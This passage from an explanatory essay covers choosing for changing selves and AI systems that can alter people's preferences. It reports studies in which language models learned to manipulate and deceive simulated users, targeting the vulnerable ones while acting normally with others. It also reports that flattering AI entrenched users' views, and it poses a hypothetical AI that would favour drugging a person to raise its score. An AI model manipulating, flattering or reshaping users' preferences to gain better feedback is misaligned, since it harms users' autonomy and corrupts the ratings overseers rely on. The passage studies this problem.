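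Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals would record how the person now imagines parenthood. He would have the AI correct definite mistakes, such as expecting an achievement to bring lasting satisfaction when it won't. But someone who doesn't know what parenthood is like hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Even someone who knows how their values will change has to decide which values to use. Sen noted in 1977, crediting Derek Parfit, that people may see their future interests differently today than they will later. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes valuing each outcome by a weighted average of its utilities for the person's past, present and future selves.

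Suppose our musician would come to love law after practising it for some years, but would become slightly disillusioned with music after some years in an orchestra. If we leave out past selves for simplicity, the utilities might look like this.

| Career | Present self | Later self in that career | Equal weights | Present self counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Law | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 |

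With equal weights, the musician should choose law, but they should choose music if their present self gets more than about 57% of the weight. Pettigrew lets people choose among a range of weights, and would also give some weight to past selves, such as one who practised the clarinet for years.

The result also depends on how we compare the selves' utilities. Choices between lotteries don't fix the unit of utility, so we could halve all of the later lawyer's utilities without changing the lawyer's preferences. With equal weights, law would then average 5, and music would win. Asking each self to compare more pairs of outcomes wouldn't tell us how to compare their utilities, just as it wouldn't for two different people. The present self may have a meta-preference about how much to defer to later selves, but the lawyer might have a different one.

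### AI systems that change what people want

An AI that gives weight to a person's later selves may have a reason to change those selves. Suppose a drug would make the musician delighted with any life. The present self values life on the drug at 0, but the later self would value it at 20. If the AI weights the two selves equally, the drug scores 10, more than either career.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues modeled an AI whose actions can change a person's preferences. They showed that training methods that assume preferences are fixed may reward the AI for changing them in ways the person doesn't want. They also compared eight definitions of what it would mean to serve someone whose preferences change. Each either allowed unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious, and they concluded that there may be no straightforward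 solution.

Armstrong's procedure gives the drug a score of 0 because it uses the musician's preferences at a single time. This removes the incentive to drug the musician. But if the musician later becomes a contented lawyer for ordinary reasons, an AI that still used the old preferences would try to get the musician back into an orchestra.

Updating the preferences brings back the incentive to change them unless something cancels it. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) described an agent that switches from one utility function to another and gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. One could try the same approach with an AI that serves a person whose preferences change. If the AI expected a score of 8 under the musician's present preferences and 20 under the altered ones, a penalty of 12 for the change would make it indifferent. It would then have no reason to change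 the musician's preferences deliberately, but also no reason to avoid changing them by accident.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), by Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, tested such influence by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users to get better feedback. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest.

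In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had participants discuss personal conflicts with an AI. Those who used a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions soon after a conversation, so they don't show that anyone's values changed permanently.

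In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead users to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects. A developer who relies on such ratings may be asking people to judge a conversation by preferences that the conversation has already changed.
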